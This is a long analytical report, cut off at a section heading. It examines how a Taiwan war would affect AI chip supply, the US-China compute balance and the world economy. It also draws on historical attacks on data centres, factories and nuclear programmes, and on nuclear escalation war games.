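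The estimates partly measure different things. A rival chipmaker could match TSMC's best process in 20 months and still need years to match its output, most of which goes into phones, computers and other products. The supply of AI chips might recover sooner than the rest of the industry, because they take up a modest number of wafers and a government could give them priority at every surviving fab. Nvidia would still have to redesign its processors for Intel's or Samsung's factories, which usually takes a year or more. Five years therefore seems a reasonable guess for the whole industry to recover, and two to three years for a reduced supply of AI chips, as long as South Korea's memory factories stay open. If the war closed those too, both would take longer.

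### Why forecasters disagree about who loses more

Analysts who look only at AI tend to think the United States would suffer more. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* points out that TSMC makes nearly all of America's compute in Taiwan, and that until recently the same was true of China's. The DeepLearning.AI article warns that if China stops depending on Taiwan's chips well before the United States does, a disruption there would hurt mainly Americans.

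Analysts who look at the whole economy find the opposite. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a break in trade. China is more exposed because its factories put chips into so many of the world's goods. The estimate is a poor guide to the effect on AI, because a country can lose its phone exports and still keep its data centres running.

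Which side would lose more also depends on when one measures. On the first day of a war, China would lose more, because it could no longer count on the chips it rents abroad. Without them, the American advantage in compute would grow from about 5:1 to about 7:1. Smuggling would also stop. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

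The balance then shifts towards China. In the calculation above, China still gets more than a quarter of the new chips it had planned for the first year, while the United States gets less than a tenth. The United States has more growth to lose because its stock of chips is growing faster.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different forecasts of China's own chip production. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation posted on a forum, starts from the numbers in *AI 2027*, where the leading American company has nine times the compute of its Chinese rival in May 2025. In the simulation, an invasion cuts the supply of new American chips to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its previous level, and the US government gives the leading company its competitors' chips. If the invasion happens in November 2026, the Chinese company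 catches up in total computing done about two years later.

China catches up in this simulation because its compute keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion. The post says that both countries would have to fall back on domestic chips, but its code slows only the American side. Epoch's forecast for Huawei suggests much slower Chinese growth. If China's factories doubled their output every year after the loss of the fabs, the United States would still have 3.7 times China's compute after three years, down from 7.2 times. In a version of the simulation where progress depends less on compute, the United States keeps its lead, provided that China has not stolen the best American model.

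The essay on Taiwan war timelines tentatively suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage, since it would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The balance would depend on whether American or Chinese factories expanded faster. If each side disabled the other's fabs, the United States would benefit because it has more installed chips.

China can also make up for poor chips with money and electricity. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a frontier model on older chips might cost up to 10 to 20 times as much. A wartime government could pay that for one model, but it would struggle to run such models for a whole economy.

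### The world economy and the money for AI

A Taiwan war would also damage the economies that pay for AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that it would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year.

| Change in GDP, first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |

Bloomberg's economists added up the effects of lost chips, lost trade and falling markets. They assume that a factory stops without a critical component, so output falls in line with chip supply. In their war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China drops by 75%. China's manufacturers face a chip shortfall of only 30%, because Beijing keeps its own older chips at home, but the collapse of trade hurts China more. The economists assume the 40% fall for Taiwan based on other modern wars.

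The true loss could be smaller if companies had stockpiled chips, or larger if nothing could replace the Taiwanese ones. In an extreme case where every industry that uses chips stopped, world output would fall by more than 15%. The model leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and it assumes that neither side strikes the other's homeland.

Collins and Erickson think the damage could exceed that of the Second World War, when world output fell by 6% in the worst year. They cite the investor Kenneth Griffin, who expected the loss of Taiwan's chips to cost the United States 5 to 10% of its GDP, a range that includes Bloomberg's figure.

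Investment in AI would be unusually exposed. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and the biggest technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis could cause a worse crash than its model allows for, because investors have bet so heavily on AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Epoch also judged that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route out of the Gulf, would probably not derail the buildout of AI compute. That is only mildly reassuring, because closing the strait would raise costs without shutting down the chip factories.

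Whether a government could replace private money depends on what happens to the fabs. If they are gone, there will be too few chips to spend most of the trillion dollars on, and a state could afford to buy what the surviving factories make and to build new ones. A blockade that ends after some months would be harder financially. The chips would come back, but the companies that had ordered them may have lost their lenders, and the government would need roughly the entire US defence budget to keep the original plans going.

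A government would have to fund AI while also paying for a war or its aftermath. Collins and Erickson note that the American economy grew nearly 2.5-fold between 1939 and 1945 because the Depression had left factories idle, and they see no such spare capacity today. A government would more likely pay for one or two priority projects than for the whole industry. China's AI companies would have less commercial income to lose. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of the six largest is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. In both countries, a programme that survived on state money would probably serve the armed forces first.

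### A war before governments take superintelligence seriously

The essay on Taiwan war timelines argues that leaders may fight over Taiwan, for reasons unrelated to AI, before they fight over AI itself. Theories of preventive attack assume that AI would be the cause. China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its armed forces reportedly aim to be ready for a Taiwan conflict by 2027, and slower growth and an ageing population could persuade its leaders that their chances will get worse. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the essay appeared, may also want to settle the matter in his lifetime.

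Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s. An invasion of Taiwan this decade, which forecasters do not treat as remote, could therefore come years before superintelligence. The essay criticises AI forecasts for usually ignoring this possibility, even though a war would change the supply of compute they rely on. But it concedes that this argument is weaker for anyone confident that by 2030 superintelligence will be close.

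Governments may also no longer be ignoring the subject. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* (2025) reported serious discussion at a congressional hearing of the idea that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2029, and Washington and Beijing have since agreed to talk about advanced AI. Beijing's view is harder to read, and Lawfare calls it debatable whether Xi and other top leaders believe that AGI is imminent.

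A government can talk about superintelligence without basing its chip policy on the expectation that it will arrive. Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200, a more advanced chip than it had been selling in China, after a pause in official sales. A government that allows such sales for commercial reasons might also offer chips to end a war. The essay warns that American negotiators who did not expect superintelligence might regard access to TSMC, or to ASML's machines, as a minor concession, or even as a new market for American companies.

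If the war began for reasons other than AI, both sides would have less cause to attack data centres, and the author thinks China's fabs would have a good chance of surviving. That could change if leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, because the fear of starting a war would no longer restrain them. In that case, the author predicts assassinations, secret crash programmes, and attacks on fabs and data centres, with little room left for safety research or agreements to slow down.

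## Past attacks on data centres, industries and weapons programmes

No country has openly attacked a great power's AI programme, so estimates of how long the damage would last come from models and informed guesses. But governments have bombed and sabotaged things that resemble parts of an AI programme, including cloud data centres, factories, nuclear plants and research stations. Most victims recovered, and many built replacements that were harder to hit. In most cases where the damage lasted, the attacker had struck repeatedly.

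### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces, and on 1 March it hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to businesses and governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

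AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones, so that a fault in one should leave the others running. AWS reported that "objects" had struck one zone in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 pm local time and started a fire, according to a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators. A second zone then lost power, and customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. AWS expected recovery to take several hours, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*.

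AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the region suffered outages, but *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes the disruption as local and limited, unlike the worldwide failures that faulty AWS software has caused.

The first strikes seem to have disabled few machines. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarises an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. According to the document, the worst-hit building had 14 server racks out of service and five more affected, along with serious structural damage, failed cooling and water from the firefighting.

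Repairs took far longer than one would expect from those numbers, partly because the war continued. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March. At the start of April an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). That month AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles, but *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported the claim as unverified.

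On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The outage had by then lasted more than six months, although AWS had first measured it in hours.

Customers who moved early lost little. Careem, a regional app company, switched to another AWS region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. Most other customers also left before the Bahrain region failed completely. Those who stayed could do little afterwards. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), an incident report from the database company MongoDB, states that workloads in Bahrain could not run, be moved elsewhere or be restored from backups by their owners.

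There is no sign that these strikes slowed AI development. They hit general cloud services, and neither Amazon's statements nor the news agencies' reports mention a lost training run or a wrecked cluster of AI chips. The effect on military uses of AI is less clear. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to learn how such centres supported enemy forces. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's model Claude. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that it is not known whether the strikes interrupted that work.

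The UAE was also building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to use 5 gigawatts and cover 26 square kilometres, that was much more like the sites China or the United States would want to hit. After the attacks, officials began to redesign it as a network of sites across the country. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, describes plans to put some facilities underground or inside mountains and to add interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

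Construction has continued on the first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad stoppages across more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, though insurance costs had risen sharply and a consultant said that some developers' boards had become more cautious. However, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had signed a lease for OpenAI's planned fifth of the campus.

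Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to scare off investors because the region still has cheap energy, long-term state funding and a good location. He also considers defending data centres "eminently feasible". By 6 May, 150 of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of its 5,208 drones had got through, so defenders had stopped about 95% of the total.

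Even at that rate, a single building is vulnerable to a large attack. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 60 at one site has about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Data centres are also easy to disable. Their chillers and generators often stand outside, and losing enough of them can shut down the site even if the server halls aren't hit. A handful of strikes put AWS out of action in Bahrain for months, although air defence seems to have been fairly successful overall, judging by Soliman's figures.

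AWS could send customers to spare machines in other countries, but few AI companies have a spare cluster as large as their largest training cluster. If that cluster were hit, a company with a saved copy of its model would still have to repair the site or move the surviving chips before it could resume training at that scale.

Iran was also firing at small neighbours within easy range of its drones, an advantage China would not have against the largest American sites.

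### Bombing factories and moving them

The Second World War provides a much longer record of one industrial power bombing another. In 1945 the US Strategic Bombing Survey examined German records and questioned the officials who had run the war economy. It found that German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while Allied bombing grew steadily heavier.

German arms output stayed high during the bombing, but it would otherwise have been higher. Many German factories had been working a single shift, so the country had unused capacity, and less than a third of the bombs the Allies dropped on Germany fell before July 1944. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that British attacks on the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, stopped the growth of arms production for much of 1943. Similarly, a country cut off from Taiwan's chips would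 still have a lot of compute, but less than it would have had with them.

The results depended heavily on what the Allies chose to bomb. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt, and American planners expected their loss to cripple tank and aircraft makers. The first raid, in August 1943, cut output to 35% of its earlier level by September. A second raid in October again did heavy damage, but the Americans lost 62 bombers and did not return for four months.

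During the pause, a German official with unlimited priority for labour and materials dispersed the industry, engineers redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and manufacturers drew on their stocks. The bombs had also damaged buildings far more than the machine tools inside them. By the autumn of 1944 bearing production had returned to its pre-raid level, and the Survey found no evidence that essential war production had suffered.

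Synthetic fuel was a much better target. Germany had little crude oil and made most of its aviation fuel from coal, in large plants full of pipes and compressors. The Allies began a sustained campaign against these plants in May 1944. Monthly output fell from an average of 316,000 tons to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, and German pilots soon had too little fuel to train or fight.

Even then, the Allies had to bomb the plants repeatedly. German repair crews kept restarting Leuna, the largest, and the Allies attacked it 22 times over a year. Its output averaged 9% of capacity for the rest of the war.

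Fuel was harder to replace than bearings because the German air force burned it every day, had small reserves and could use nothing else. The plants were also hard to disperse, and by then Allied fighters could escort the bombers all the way. Chip factories, like the fuel plants, are few, complicated and almost impossible to move. But installed chips keep working when the supply stops, so a shortage would take longer to have an effect.

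Data centres are more like the bearing plants, because an owner may be able to save the valuable equipment when the building is wrecked. But chips are more fragile than machine tools, which could survive a collapsed roof. Fire, smoke or water may ruin a rack of chips.

The Survey also noted that the Allies made few deliberate attacks on German power stations, partly because they thought the grid could easily move electricity between regions to make up for losses. It concluded that they were wrong and that Germany had very little spare power. An attacker who hit the power supply of an AI programme would not have to find every data centre, though generators or repairs might restore power to the most important sites first.

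The Soviet Union protected its factories by moving them. As the German army advanced in 1941, railway crews carried the equipment of more than 1,500 industrial enterprises to the Urals, the Volga, Siberia and Central Asia. According to official Soviet figures, industrial output fell by more than half between June and November. Some machines arrived damaged or without the parts they needed, and workers began production in buildings without roofs. But a tank factory from Kharkov was making T-34s in the Urals about ten weeks after its last engineers left Kharkov. In 1942 the country made nearly four times as many tanks as in 1941.

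Chips would be much easier to transport. One of Nvidia's racks of 72 recent AI chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so roughly a hundred heavy lorries could carry 100,000 chips. The owner would then need a site with nearly 200 megawatts of power and a cooling system to match. Soviet workers could start a lathe in an unfinished shed, but densely packed AI chips would overheat within moments without cooling. A government could evacuate its compute in weeks if it had prepared empty, powered buildings before the war, but it might need a year or more if it had to build them afterwards.

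Distance protected the Soviet factories as well. German bombers could rarely reach the Urals, and German planners had no satellites to locate the factories after they moved. China and the United States could watch many of each other's convoys and new grid connections by satellite, and long-range missiles could reach the chips wherever they were moved. The attacker would still have to find the chips again after each move, which takes time and may fail if the defender uses ordinary-looking buildings.

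### Sabotage and bombing of nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes resemble AI programmes in a way that tank factories do not, because a rival may attack them out of fear of what they will eventually produce. Four well-documented attacks had very different results:

| Attack | What the target lost | Recovery | What the defender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian commandos at Vemork, 1943 | About 500 kg of heavy water and the equipment that produced it | Production resumed within months | More guards, and evacuation after a later air raid |
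| Israeli air raid on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A research reactor | Iraq never rebuilt it | A secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm, at Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months | More centrifuges |
| Israeli and American bombing of Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants, centrifuges and at least 14 scientists | Estimates from a few months to two years or more | No inspectors at the bombed sites |

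German physicists wanted heavy water to slow neutrons in an experimental reactor, and the plant at Vemork in occupied Norway was their only large source. British troops sent in gliders failed to reach it in November 1942. Norwegian commandos sabotaged it three months later, but the Germans repaired the equipment. American bombers attacked in November 1943, and Germany decided to move the remaining stock. Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it in February 1944, ending the supply a year after the first successful attack.

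The delay probably made no difference to whether Germany got a bomb. German officials had already concluded in 1942 that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time for the war, and gave the work modest resources. Vemork mattered only because German physicists had chosen heavy water over graphite, partly on the basis of misleading measurements of impure graphite. The American team built a working graphite reactor in December 1942. A chokepoint in AI could likewise disappear if engineers found a method that needed less of the scarce component, although replacing advanced chips altogether would be much harder than changing the material in a reactor.

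In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for weapons. Supporters of the raid argue that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq lost its quickest route to plutonium, and France did not replace the reactor.

Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to question this account in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack, only a drifting effort that might have led to one. The raid persuaded Saddam to start a secret programme based on enriching uranium, which was slower and technically harder. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability others dispute, claimed that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and investment in it from $400 million to $10 billion.

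Both sides can be partly right. The raid closed one route to a weapon and gave Iraq a much stronger motive to take another. After ten years of waste and mismanagement, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon but still had none. Nobody can know how far the original programme would have got. The new programme was also harder to find, which was the more troubling result for an attacker. When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in January 1991, they had two nuclear sites on their target list. United Nations inspectors later uncovered more than twenty, and it was their work on the ground that ended the programme.

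Stuxnet was the first known cyberattack to break industrial equipment on a large scale. The worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, took over centrifuge controllers at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, so engineers wasted time looking for faults in the machines. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

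Some Israeli officials said at the time that technical troubles had delayed an Iranian bomb by years. But the analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attacks, and that discovering the worm had helped Iran improve its defences. The centrifuges were cheap, unreliable machines that Iran could make itself. AI chips are far more valuable, and a country that lost 10% of them to undetected malware might be unable to buy replacements during a war.

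The bombing of Iran in June 2025 used far more force. Israel attacked nuclear sites and killed scientists, and the United States then dropped 14 of its largest conventional bombs on the buried plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. President Trump announced that the sites had been "obliterated". Official estimates of the setback soon diverged:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
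| Leaked preliminary report from the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months |
| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Some enrichment could restart within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| CIA director | Years to rebuild several key facilities |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Iran might have been able to run a few centrifuges within months and still have needed years to rebuild everything. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. If that material survived, a small hidden plant might be enough to enrich it the rest of the way. Officials also had political reasons to favour longer or shorter estimates, and inspectors could not visit the damaged halls.

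The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and gave the nuclear programme as one of their reasons. Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites in the eight months since the earlier campaign, so nobody outside Iran had a reliable baseline for judging what the second one added. The earlier campaign was the most destructive conventional attack on a nuclear programme, but it left the attackers unsure enough, or worried enough, to attack again within a year.

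An attacker who bombed an AI programme would face the same uncertainty about what had survived. Photographs of a ruined data centre would not show where the owner had put its spare chips or its best model. A model's weights would be harder to track down than enriched uranium, because copies can be kept in several places at once. Killing researchers would deprive the programme of some knowledge that is hard to write down, but many other people share that knowledge.

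AI programmes also have a weakness that the nuclear programmes lacked. Iraq and Iran needed enough material for a few bombs and could then stop producing it. A country competing in AI constantly needs vast numbers of chips, too many for a small hidden site. An attack that pushed an AI programme into hiding might leave it running but much smaller than its rival's.

### Wars that sped up research

War has also shortened the time it takes to turn a scientific idea into a working technology. The most famous case is the Manhattan Project, which the US Army took over in the summer of 1942. The project tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. At its height it employed about 130,000 people, and it cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

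Money sped up the Manhattan Project mainly by letting its leaders build huge plants for several methods of producing bomb material at once, since they did not know which would work. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took only about 4% of the spending. The production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took most of the rest.

Other fields advanced quickly too. In September 1940, Britain gave the United States its cavity magnetron, which made compact and precise radar possible. American companies soon made it in large numbers, and a new radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew to about 4,000 people. In mid-1942 the United States had enough penicillin to treat about ten patients, and by the Normandy landings two years later it had more than two million doses.

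The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency, managed much of this work. It placed over 2,200 contracts with universities and firms. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that the places where the agency spent most went on producing more patents and high-technology jobs for decades.

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American manufacturing became less productive between 1941 and 1948, because firms had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and work around shortages. Vannevar Bush, who ran the research office, estimated in 1945 that the war had also kept about 150,000 students from earning science and technology degrees. A crash programme can therefore speed up the projects a government chooses while slowing the rest of science and industry.

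The United States could do this partly because no enemy bomber could reach its laboratories in Tennessee and New Mexico. The engineers building the plants had electricity, steel and undamaged railways. They also had a clear goal, because a bomb would either explode or not, and physicists already had good reason to think it could work.

Germany's weapons researchers worked without that safety. In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, where engineers were developing the V-2 rocket, and delayed the project by perhaps two months. Germany moved production into tunnels in the Harz mountains, where thousands of prisoners died, and began firing the rockets at London and Paris in September 1944. The programme survived because production was protected underground and the regime fully supported it. The rockets still contributed little to the war, because each carried only about a tonne of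 explosive and could not hit anything smaller than a city.

A war could accelerate AI in a similar way if the government pooled the country's chips for one project, as in the simulation of strikes on compute. The government could also save time by speeding up permits and settling commercial disputes. Extra money would help less than it did in 1942, because companies already spend almost thirty times the Manhattan Project's total cost on AI every year, and a chip shortage would limit what more money could buy.

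A wartime AI programme's goal would be harder to define than the Manhattan Project's. Engineers told to build superintelligence would not know which methods would work or when they had succeeded, and generals might prefer tools for targeting and cyberattack to a long research effort. The engineers would at least have early versions to test and improve, which the Manhattan Project did not. AI systems that speed up research could also make up for some of the people lost to military service.

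These cases differ most from a war between the United States and China in how safe the attacker's homeland was. Iraq, wartime Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Manhattan Project's scientists worked beyond the range of enemy bombers. A country that attacked the leading American or Chinese AI sites would strike the home territory of a nuclear power, whose missiles could reach the attacker's own data centres and cities within about half an hour.

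## Nuclear escalation and what it would do to AI development

A fight over Taiwan or AI could turn nuclear even if neither government planned it. In the most detailed public war games, players who used nuclear weapons usually did so because they were losing on the ground, regardless of what the enemy had bombed. The effect on AI would depend mainly on how many weapons the two countries used and what they hit.

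### Arsenals and declared policies

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but enough to destroy its largest cities. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the Chinese stockpile at about 600 warheads, with more in production. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) gives estimates for the three largest arsenals:

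| Country | Military stockpile | On missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,800 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,800 |
| China | 620 | 34 |

China keeps most of its warheads in storage, separate from the missiles that would carry them. According to a draft Pentagon report described in Dnevni avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*, China has probably put more than 100 intercontinental missiles into silos near its border with Mongolia. If the estimate of 34 mounted warheads is right, most of those missiles don't have warheads yet. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 95 a year to reach that number, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates that it added about 20 in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February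 2026, and China has never accepted a limit on its own arsenal.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first. Mark Cancian and two colleagues note in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), a report for CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the United States has never made that promise. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed nuclear use in a narrow range of cases. Some American strategists have proposed using nuclear weapons against a Chinese invasion fleet.

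Analysts disagree about whether China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if it were losing a war. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, warned that China would use nuclear weapons if American forces struck the mainland, and officials quickly disowned the remark. The Pentagon judged in 2023 that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if defeat gravely threatened Communist Party rule.

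### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

American commanders defending Taiwan would want to hit the ports, airfields and missile bases that supported the invasion, and many of these are on the mainland. Chinese leaders might see such strikes as the start of an attack on the country itself. Strikes on AI sites would reach much further inland. One of the new silo fields is in Inner Mongolia, the same region as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Chinese officers who saw American missiles heading for the region would have minutes to guess whether the target was the silos or the data centre.

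American officers would have a similar problem. If China tried to hit the data centre in Memphis with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, nobody in Washington could tell before impact whether the warheads were nuclear.

Even a campaign that tried to avoid nuclear targets could hit some by accident, because China's conventional and nuclear missiles are hard to tell apart and the same command posts may control both. A government that sees its nuclear missiles being destroyed has a reason to fire the rest while it can, which strategists call "use or lose" pressure. Attacking satellites that detect missile launches creates the same danger. American officials have told their Chinese counterparts that an attack on these satellites would cross a red line, but Chinese strategists answer that the satellites are legitimate targets because they also guide conventional attacks.

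A country's precautions against a nuclear attack can look like preparations to launch one. Mark Cancian estimates that China would need about a month to move its warheads out of storage, fit them to missiles and disperse the launchers, and could not hide any of it. China might avoid the delay by keeping some missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. This would protect those missiles from a first strike but make a false alarm much more dangerous.

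### What happened in the war games

CSIS and MIT ran their game 15 times with 85 experts. It begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, and each turn covers three and a half days. The players act as regional commanders for the United States, China and Japan. They direct conventional forces but can only recommend nuclear use to their political leaders, who are played by the organisers. The organisers approved every request, without telling the players in advance, because they wanted to study as many cases of nuclear use as possible. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how likely nuclear use is.

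The organisers varied where American forces could strike on the Chinese mainland (anywhere, only at clearly non-nuclear targets, or nowhere) and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

In 12 games the Chinese team faced defeat, usually between the third and fifth weeks, after losing too many of the ships that supplied its troops on Taiwan. Seven of those teams used nuclear weapons, nearly always against Taiwanese ground forces. The American replies led to very different endings:

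| American reply | Games | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the war | 2 | China keeps an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attack China's nuclear forces | 1 | China strikes American cities and keeps an enclave |
| Attack Chinese cities, or military targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war, with hundreds of millions of casualties |
| Use fewer than ten weapons on Chinese troops in Taiwan | 1 | Return to the position before the war |

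In an eighth game, the American team used nuclear weapons first. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week of the war, and this team wrongly concluded that it was losing. It fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, which would have killed at least 10 million people immediately. Matthew Cancian's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that in both games with such an attack, China's surviving mobile missiles destroyed several American cities.

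In the war games, no Chinese team seriously considered a nuclear reply to American strikes on the mainland or to the loss of missile submarines, nuclear warheads or command posts. In one game, the American team deliberately attacked China's nuclear forces and leaders with conventional weapons, and the Chinese team stayed calm because it could still destroy many American cities.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Chinese players could see their remaining warheads on a board, while a real commander whose radars and communications had failed would not know how many were left. CNAS (2023) also reports an exercise in which the Chinese team responded to attacks on the mainland by using a low-yield nuclear weapon on Guam. According to Mark Cancian, that exercise was set in 2030, and in a companion exercise set in 2027, the Chinese team had a less developed arsenal and used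 no nuclear weapons. Two exercises are too few to show whether the difference in arsenals explains the different outcomes. In the CSIS games, low-yield weapons only slightly influenced the decision whether to use nuclear weapons.

The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* is more optimistic about stopping a nuclear war once it has begun. Its exercise introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war set in 2030, and the paper concludes that the two sides could avoid a large strategic exchange, though the fighting might drag on. In the CSIS games, five of the eight wars with nuclear strikes on land or sea targets spread to American or Chinese cities. Most players in both projects were American experts, and only about a quarter of those on CSIS's Chinese teams specialised in China. This evidence suggests that a nuclear war could stay limited, but neither government could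 count on that.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, gives each government a reason to wait in a crisis. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, warns that rapid AI progress could remove that reason. If one country seemed likely to develop a way to destroy its rival's whole deterrent, the rival might start a war before the technology existed. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence chiefs tell their leaders that another nuclear power will be able to destroy their deterrent within three months. It predicts tensions worse than at the peak of the Cold War, with a high risk of both accidents and deliberate attack.

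*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes one way this could happen. Missile submarines survive because they are hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing research ten times faster from 2030, the field would complete a century's worth of work by 2040. The US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines would then face sensors that nobody had expected until long after the submarines retired. Better superconductors, for example, could make it easier to detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. The tenfold speed-up is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues stress that evidence on how much AI accelerates science is still limited.

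In a simple comparison of two countries, the weaker one has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, because it can adjust. An abrupt jump in AI gives it a much stronger motive.

Other specialists doubt that AI could make a first strike safe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on the dangers of the race. In his chapter, Fearon argues that mutual vulnerability will last because an attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once with a plan it could never test in full. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were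 technically impossible.

The war games partly support Mueller's point. Chinese players tolerated attacks on their nuclear forces because they were sure that enough of those forces would survive. If AI made real leaders doubt this, the same attacks could give them a reason to fire, even if Fearon was right about the technology.

Cotton-Barratt hopes better analysis would help leaders recognise a peaceful way out. In a comment on the essay, Juan Garcia doubted that information would be enough, citing pandemic research in which campaigns to change people's minds had little effect on their behaviour. Cotton-Barratt replied that a few people decide whether to wage nuclear war, and that they may be more open to argument than the general public.

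### A few weapons at sea or on military sites

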